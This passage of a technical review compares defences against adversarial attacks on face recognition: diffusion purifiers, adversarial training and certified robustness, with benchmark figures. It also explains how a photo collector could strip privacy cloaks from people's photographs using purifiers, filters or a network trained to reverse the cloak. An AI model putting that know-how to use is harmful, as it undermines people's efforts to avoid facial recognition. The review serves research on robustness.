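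On the PGD faces, DBLP restored accuracy to 82.4% for ArcFace, 98.8% for FaceNet and 91.0% for MobileFaceNet. OSCP, another fast purifier, did better on ArcFace, at 86.8%, and slightly worse on the other two. These are the best purification results on faces so far, but Huang and colleagues don't report the accuracy for unaltered faces, the match threshold or the noise level for this test, all of which an operator would need. On faces, they also report no attack that took the purifier into account. On ImageNet, DBLP lowered accuracy on unaltered images only from 80.55% to 78.2%, but classifying objects depends less on fine detail than recognizing faces does.

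The purifiers changed the pictures more than the attacks did. Compared with the clean image, DiffPure's output had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.11 decibels and DBLP's had 26.03. These ratios correspond to typical changes of about 16 and 13 per colour value, while the ImageNet attacks in the study were limited to 4 or 8. Purification can still work because the purifier's changes are not designed to fool the network. For faces, changes this large need to be tested on unaltered photographs. The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues remains more informative because it reports noise level, genuine rejections and running time together.

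### When the attack is part of a plausible face

A diffusion purifier works by making an image more like the photographs it was trained on. Pixel noise is rare in those photographs, so the model tends to remove it. Generative attacks, however, change the face in ways that are common in photographs. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, for example, describes one that alters the person's expression. DiffAIM, from *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025), steers the face towards another identity while a diffusion model is generating it. It isn't obvious why a purifier would undo a slightly wider smile. Such changes also tend to be coarse, so moderate noise doesn't hide them.

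The best available measurement is for objects, not faces. Huang and colleagues tested DBLP on ImageNet against Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to make its perturbations look more natural. With DBLP, a classifier's accuracy was 63.0% against Diff-PGD and 74.2% against ordinary PGD with the same limit of 8, even though Diff-PGD ran for only 10 steps and ordinary PGD for 200. With DiffPure, accuracy against Diff-PGD was 53.8%. These results support the argument, but Diff-PGD still limits how much each pixel can change, so it is a much milder test than a redrawn jaw line.

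However, an attacker who uses a diffusion model has to get the changes through the model's own denoising, which can remove them. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) reports that an earlier tool, DiffProtect, lost some of its protective effect this way, and proposes a method to reduce the loss. A change that barely survived the attacker's denoising might therefore not survive a defender's purification.

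A direct test would purify, at several noise levels, faces produced by attacks such as DiffAttack, then measure their similarity to the source and the target. It would also need human judges to decide whether each altered face really looks like the target, because if it does, a purifier that preserves identity should leave it as it is.

### Faces that are already small

No published study seems to have tested purification on small, blurred probes. It would probably work badly, because the noise it adds averages out over enlarged pixels. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels of a 16-pixel face by 8, and the system enlarges the face to 256 pixels. Each change now covers about 16×16 pixels, and averaging over that area reduces noise with a standard deviation of 38 to about 2.4. The perturbation would remain visible through the noise, so the purifier would probably keep it.

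Adding the noise before enlargement would hide the perturbation much better. But in a 16-pixel image, an eye may cover only two or three pixels. Noise that changes each of them by 38 would hide the eye too, so the diffusion model would have to generate one without that information from the original.

Invented detail is also a problem when nobody has attacked the image. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on celebrity photographs, and such a model may sharpen a blurred face by adding typical features that the person doesn't have. Two results are consistent with this. The error rate in their test doubled with super-resolution, although their faces were already 112 pixels wide, and Luevano and colleagues found that accuracy on TinyFace dropped with super-resolution.

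Purification might help some small faces, since a sharper image is closer to what the recogniser trained on. An operator could test this by purifying unaltered probes of each size and counting how many more the system misses. Leaving unflagged images alone, as FaceGuard does, would limit the damage, but only if the detector doesn't flag blur as tampering.

### Removing privacy cloaks

A company that collects photographs can use the same tools to remove privacy cloaks. If someone had perturbed their photographs on purpose, the rise from 34.27% to 77.46% with FaceGuard would mean that the system could now recognise them in most of their pictures.

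Wang and colleagues report a similar figure for DiffPure. Before purification, InsightFace failed to match 98.30% of SGADV faces with the person actually shown. Afterwards it failed on only 20.08%, even with the higher threshold. These were impersonation attacks rather than cloaks, but in both cases the perturbation hid the person's identity and purification largely restored it.

Purification suits a collector of photographs better than a checkpoint. The collector can wait the roughly 11 days one machine would take to purify a million photographs at 0.9 seconds per face. Ruining some of the pictures is also less of a problem when the collector has several of each person.

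Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, tested ways to remove the protection added by Chameleon, a tool that makes a personal mask for each user's photographs. DiffPure weakened the protection, as did CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one style to another. A network trained specifically to reverse the cloak weakened the protection more. A collector could make training pairs for such a network by running original photographs through a public cloaking tool.

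Their own cloak, ARFP, trains against a network that tries to restore the original face. It also uses a secret key meant to let only the owner recover the photograph. When the cloak was left in place, eight recognisers failed to identify ten people in an average of 95.91% of their photographs, though the percentages suggest only 10 to 16 photographs per person. Zhang and colleagues report that ARFP also resisted the removal methods they tested better than Chameleon did.

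A cloak designed to withstand a known purifier may well still work after purification, since the adaptive attack on DiffPure almost always succeeded. However, the collector can switch to a different purifier.

#### Cloaks against image generators

Some cloaks are meant to disrupt image generators rather than face recognisers. DreamBooth retrains an image generator on a few photographs of a person so that it can produce new pictures of them. Tools such as Anti-DreamBooth perturb the photographs to disrupt that training. Their results don't show whether a face recogniser would still match the perturbed photographs.

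In *Fragile by Design* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested four of these tools under conditions that favoured the person using them, who had full knowledge of the generator that the collector would retrain. After purification, none of the four still prevented DreamBooth from learning the person's face. The collector could purify the images without a diffusion model, by applying a bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves strong edges, and then a similar filter that restores some of the structure. Both filters are available in free software.

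The researchers also tried GrIDPure, which avoids the heavy noise that can make DiffPure distort a face. It divides a large picture into overlapping squares, purifies each one lightly several times, and blends every result with the previous version:

$$x_{i+1} = (1 - \gamma)\,\tilde{x}_i + \gamma\, x_i$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the newly purified square, and a higher γ keeps more of the previous version. One of the four tools, HF-ADB, puts stronger perturbations into the fine detail of the picture. Its perturbations resisted purification better than those of the other three tools, but they gave little protection even before purification.

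AntiPure, from *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), generates perturbations designed to survive diffusion purification. In tests on VGGFace2, the generated faces scored 0.5475 for resemblance to the real person, compared with 0.6061 for PhotoGuard, an older tool, which is a modest improvement. Cropping and re-enlarging the protected photographs strengthened the protection because it magnified the artefacts.

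## Training recognition networks to resist perturbations

Adversarial training changes the recognition network itself, whereas detectors and purifiers leave it as easy to fool as before. Engineers attack the network while it is learning and train it on the altered images, so it needs no extra step when it is in use.

### One step of adversarial training

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark for face recognition, write the goal of adversarial training as

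$$\min_{\omega, W} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\big(f(x_i + \eta_i),\, y_i,\, W\big)$$

Here *f* is the network that computes the embedding, ω stands for its parameters, and *W* holds the weight vectors of the people in the training set. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation η that raises the loss most for a photograph. The outer minimum is the engineer's problem, which is to find parameters that keep the loss low even then. No one can solve either exactly, so training alternates between them. In the benchmark's main version, one step goes as follows:

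1. The program takes a batch of photographs and attacks them with nine steps of PGD. Each step moves the colour values by 1, on the 0 to 255 scale, with a cap of 8 on the total change.
2. It then holds the altered photographs fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the parameters, and adjusts them so that the network gives the altered faces their correct names.

Each update changes the network slightly, so the program has to compute new perturbations for the next batch. Each step requires nine gradients for the attack and one for the update, so it takes about ten times as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

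### Why a stable label is not enough

The loss in that formula trains the network to keep predicting the correct label when an image is perturbed. A deployed system, however, compares embeddings, mostly of people who were not in the training set, so the embedding has to stay stable.

A face's embedding can move a long way without changing the label a classifier assigns. Suppose the centres of different people's embeddings in the training set lie at right angles. Two photographs of one man could each be 40 degrees from his centre, in opposite directions, and a classifier would still name both correctly. But they would be 80 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.17, so a verification system with a threshold of 0.36 would reject the pair. ArcFace's margin reduces how far embeddings can move in this way, but only for people in the training set.

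The remedy is to aim the inner attack at the embedding. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, do this with groups of three photographs. The program alters a photograph *a* to lower its similarity to another photograph *p* of the same person. It then looks through the batch for the photograph *n* of somebody else that most resembles the altered image *a′*, and trains the network to lower

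$$\ell = \big[\cos(f(n), f(a')) - \cos(f(p), f(a')) + \mu\big]_+$$

If *a′* scores 0.40 with the right person and 0.35 with the stranger, and the margin μ is 0.2, the loss is 0.15. The loss reaches zero once the right person's score is at least 0.2 higher than the stranger's. The formula uses no names or class weights, so the network trains on the same kind of comparison it will make in use.

### The RobFR benchmark

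In RobFR, Yang and colleagues compared 15 ordinary networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services. For each attack, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the system's decision about a pair of photographs, and reported the median over many pairs. They trained their robust networks on the label loss but tested them with attacks on the embedding.

The table gives their results on Labeled Faces in the Wild for an attacker with full access. The L-infinity column is for BIM with 20 steps. The L2 column is for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they adapted to embeddings. It gives the typical change per colour value. Each cell shows evasion first, then impersonation.

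| System | Accuracy on unaltered pairs (%) | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary networks | 98.2 to 99.7 | 1.06–1.78 / 0.77–1.41 | 0.54–0.85 / 0.39–0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.77 / 2.23 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 4.56 / 4.77 | 1.86 / 2.02 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 91.3 | 10.34 / 10.23 | 2.06 / 2.14 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES, a variant) | 91.0 | 10.59 / 10.30 | 2.38 / 2.51 |
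| Adversarial training with the ArcFace loss | 87.7 | 9.89 / 11.42 | 1.86 / 2.35 |
| Adversarial training with the AM-Softmax loss | 85.0 | 9.88 / 10.64 | 2.00 / 2.41 |

An attacker using BIM had to make changes at least five times as large to fool the adversarially trained networks as to fool ordinary ones. But the PGD-trained network misjudged 8.7% of unaltered pairs, about 20 times as many as the network with JPEG compression, and the networks trained with face-specific losses misjudged even more.

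The robust networks had all been trained against an L-infinity cap, and their advantage shrank in the L2 column, where the attacker could spread the change unevenly. Against L2 attacks, random resizing did almost as well as PGD training and kept an accuracy of 99.4%. However, an attacker could probably undo much of the protection from resizing by averaging the gradient over many random sizes.

High accuracy did not make the ordinary networks robust. ArcFace and CosFace were among the most accurate of their time, but BIM needed a median change of only 1.5 or less to stop either from recognizing a face. Larger networks resisted attacks somewhat better than small ones, and the choice of network affected robustness more than the choice of loss.

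BIM needed a smaller change for impersonation than for evasion in 14 of the 15 ordinary networks, although Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder. This is probably because they chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy, which for ArcFace corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.28. An attacker whose similarity to the target starts at 0.05 would have to raise it by 0.23 to impersonate them, while a genuine pair that starts at 0.70 would have to drop by 0.42 to evade recognition.

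### Newer networks and semantic attacks

Shapira and colleagues train against visible edits to a face, such as slight ageing or a turn of the head. Their attack, BoundStyle, finds the input that makes the image generator StyleGAN3 reproduce a photograph, then shifts that input by at most β to lower the face's similarity to the person's enrolment image. The full attack takes about eight seconds per image, which is too slow for training, so the training version uses 3 steps instead of 30. They then add two steps of PGD with a cap of 24.

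This training was applied to two networks that had already finished ordinary training. The next table shows the percentage of genuine pairs that one of them, a ResNet, accepted before and after the additional training, when the attacker had full access to the network. DiffPrivate is a diffusion-based attack that was not used in the additional training.

| Attack | Labeled Faces in the Wild | VGG-Face |
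|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 → 99.5 | 100 → 100 |
| BoundStyle, β = 1 | 93.5 → 97.7 | 84.0 → 88.5 |
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 70.8 → 84.3 | 59.6 → 65.4 |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 39.5 → 50.7 | 34.6 → 35.3 |
| DiffPrivate, limit 4 | 71.8 → 86.6 | 30.3 → 41.9 |
| DiffPrivate, limit 6 | 33.8 → 47.2 | 17.4 → 18.1 |

The gains are modest, and on VGG-Face they disappear under the strongest attacks. That test used 156 pairs, so a rise of 0.7 points corresponds to a single pair. The strongest attacks matter less in practice because they also made the faces much harder for people to recognise.

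Unlike the networks in RobFR, these showed no loss of accuracy on unaltered faces, but the test could hardly have detected one. It used only 372 genuine pairs, and its threshold, which accepted one stranger in 100, was lenient enough to hide a considerable drop in accuracy.

The attacker's knowledge of the network made a large difference. The other hardened network, a RepVGG, accepted 88.9% of genuine pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild when the attacker had run DiffPrivate at its strongest setting on the unhardened version. It accepted 50.0% when the attacker had run DiffPrivate on the hardened network itself. An operator who publishes the hardened network or sells it openly should plan for the lower figure.

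In the same study, purifying images with DiffPure raised the ResNet's acceptance rate for DiffPrivate faces by up to 36.6 points, but lowered it for BoundStyle faces by up to 6 points. DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise along with its visible edits, and a purifier can remove that noise. It is less able to remove BoundStyle's changes, because they are part of a plausible face.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test, a competition track in which teams trained recognisers to withstand attacks. The hidden test set had 44,000 evasion images and 220,000 impersonation images. The organisers computed their attacks on a public ArcFace model and not on the entries, so the test measures resistance to attacks that transfer from another model. Two of the four evasion methods damaged the image crudely, one by corrupting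 the leading bits of the pixel values and the other by drawing a grid of black lines over the face. A network could therefore raise its score just by handling poor-quality images well.

### Training on badly aligned crops

*ARoFace* (Ebrahimi Saadabadi, Rahimi Malakshan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same minimum and maximum for a different purpose. Face detectors make more mistakes on blurred faces, so the crop is often slightly rotated, shifted or wrongly scaled. When the researchers added small errors of this kind to test images, networks still performed well on sharp faces. On low-quality faces, the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 1 in 100,000 fell by more than 50%.

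Their method searches for the misalignment that hurts the network most:

$$\min_\psi \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x, y) \in D} \Big[ L(x, y) + \max_{\theta \in S} L\big(T_\theta(x),\, y\big) \Big]$$

*T* transforms the whole image using the four numbers in θ, which are an angle, two shifts and a scale. The search follows the gradient with respect to these numbers, as PGD does with pixels, and chooses its step size at random so that the misalignments vary. The network, with parameters ψ, then trains on the aligned and misaligned versions together.

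The researchers limit the total distance the transformation moves the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. A pixel norm would be a poor limit, since shifting a photograph by one pixel greatly changes many pixel values without changing how the face looks. The researchers report gains of 4.3% in the rank-one hit rate on IJB-S and 2.63% on TinyFace.

Like IJB-B and IJB-C, these benchmarks contain poor photographs but no adversarial pixels, so the gains may not carry over to adversarial attacks. ARoFace trains the network to ignore changes that four numbers can describe, but an attacker who perturbs a 112×112 input can change 37,632 values and avoid those four directions altogether. Training on blurred faces has a similar limit. The network may rely less on fine detail, but an attacker can alter coarse patterns too. Ordinary disturbances also don't follow the gradient, so they usually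 move the embedding much less than a deliberate change of the same strength.

When Shapira and colleagues trained a network on pixel perturbations alone, its resistance to BoundStyle changed by only about one point in either direction. An older defence that trains on adversarial patches usually reduced that resistance. Massoli and colleagues found that training on mixed image sizes also had an uneven effect on attacks.

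Robustness to misalignment might even help some attackers. In the experiments by Croft and colleagues, shifting the crop often spoiled a perturbation. A network that responds to a shifted face as it does to a well-aligned one may also respond to a shifted perturbation as it would to an unshifted one. ARoFace seems more likely to help against attacks that warp the geometry of a face, although these can bend the face in ways that its four numbers cannot describe.

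### What a guarantee would state

All these results concern particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn them. A certificate covers every perturbation up to some size, whatever method produced it. For a genuine pair, with *x* as the probe, *r* as the enrolment image and τ as the threshold, a certificate with radius *R* states that

$$\cos\big(f(x + \delta),\, f(r)\big) \geq \tau \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 < R$$

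For two strangers, the certificate guarantees that the similarity stays below τ. Each pair has its own radius, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test pairs that the system judges correctly and that have a radius of at least a given size.

One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A network *F* is *L*-Lipschitz if

$$\|F(x + \delta) - F(x)\|_2 \leq L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

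for all images and perturbations. If *L* is 1, a perturbation of length *R* moves the embedding by at most *R*. Suppose the embedding has length *N* before the system normalises it, and lies at an angle θ from the template, where the threshold corresponds to an angle θ_τ. Simple geometry then gives a safe radius of

$$R = N \sin(\theta_\tau - \theta)$$

for a genuine pair when the gap is less than 90 degrees. With ArcFace's threshold of 0.36 and a genuine pair that scores 0.70, the gap is about 23 degrees. If *N* is 1 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, *R* is 0.40. Spread evenly over a 112×112 colour image, that is a change of only about 0.5 per value on the 0 to 255 scale. To cover a change of 8 in every value, *N* would have to be about 15.

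In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved that a 1-Lipschitz network is enough for a certificate even for people who were not in the training set, which they describe as the first such result for face recognition. They also found that the radius is proportional to the length of the embedding, as in the formula above. The radius was very small when they applied an existing training method to typical recognisers. They report much better radii from an alternative training method, but only in relative terms, as "large upper bounds", so the paper is stronger evidence that a certificate is possible than of how strong a perturbation a working system could tolerate.

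Embedding length is limited because a 1-Lipschitz network can't place the embeddings of two photographs further apart than the photographs are in pixel space. The network can give everyone a long embedding and keep different people at wide angles only if their photographs differ enough.

An operator can't easily certify an existing network instead. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), every feed-forward network built from standard layers, apart from attention layers, has some constant *L*, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on *L* that is usually far too high. For fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the limit would be more than 600 million, and the certified radius would shrink by the same factor. Better estimates take a lot of computation, and *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition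 Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) calls formal analysis of this kind extremely time-consuming. If a network is designed to have a known constant, computing the certificate takes only one ordinary run of the network.

#### Guarantees against other changes

Researchers have also tried to certify face recognition against visible changes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) computes limits on the share of altered versions of a face, such as those with the head turned, for which the network's decision stays the same. Its test used 100 pairs of 64×64-pixel photographs.

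*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise many times and takes the most common answer. If the top answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, *R* is 0.64. Here the noise and the radius apply to semantic changes in the face, not to pixels. Certified accuracy was "remarkably low", although the networks had withstood the attacks in the same study fairly well. The study concludes that stronger attacks could fool them. That goes too far, because a low certificate means only that the method couldn't rule such attacks out.

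A certificate is also limited to images within its radius. Kim and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Paik, tested their attack, which uses generated faces, on adversarially trained networks and on the certified one, and reported that even the certified network was potentially vulnerable. The proof still holds, because a generated face doesn't have to stay within the radius.

### What retraining costs

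Adversarial training replaces the recogniser, whereas a detector or purifier is a separate module that an operator can add to a finished system and remove if it causes trouble. Shapira and colleagues needed four days on eight graphics processors to train each network, plus about nine processor-days to prepare the training images. They also had to repeat the training to find good settings. An operator who buys recognition software usually can't retrain it and depends on the vendor to do so.

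As with any change of network, the operator has to recompute every template from its enrolment image and choose a new threshold. At 1,000 faces a second, recomputing the templates for a gallery of 12 million would take only a little over three hours. But an operator who had kept only the templates and not the photographs, perhaps to protect people's privacy, would have to ask everyone to enrol again and run both networks until they had done so.

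Training the new network to imitate the old one's embeddings of clean photographs, as the student network imitated its teacher in the cross-resolution training by Massoli and colleagues, might avoid this. The old templates might then remain usable, though an operator would have to measure how many genuine users the new network rejects when it is used with the old templates.

A company that collects photographs from the web has kept the images, so it can re-enrol the faces with little effort. Shapira and colleagues note that their hardened networks still recognise faces in photographs that people have edited to protect their privacy.

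#### Accuracy at strict thresholds

The loss of accuracy is probably the largest drawback, and the published figures understate it. RobFR measured accuracy at each network's best threshold, and StyleAT measured it at a false positive rate of 1 in 100. Logins under NIST's rules and searches of large galleries need much stricter settings.

As a rough model of what could happen there, suppose that the scores of genuine pairs and of strangers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that both kinds of error are equally common at the threshold used in RobFR.

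| Accuracy in RobFR | Genuine pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6% (JPEG compression) | 99% | 94% |
| 91.3% (PGD training) | 36% | 16% |

Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so the percentages are only illustrative. But a fall from 99.6% to 91.3% could turn a usable system into one that rejects most of its genuine users. FaceGuard, by comparison, caused almost no drop in the recognition of unaltered faces at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000.

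The module's advantage is smaller when attackers adapt to it. An adversarially trained network has no separate check for them to get past. Purifiers can also be slow, while adversarial training doesn't increase the time a network takes to process a face.

An operator could combine detection with hardening by keeping both an unhardened and a hardened network and sending only faces the detector flags to the hardened one. The hardened network's lower accuracy would then seldom affect ordinary users. However, each person would need two templates, one from each network, and an adversarial face that the detector missed would still reach the unhardened network.
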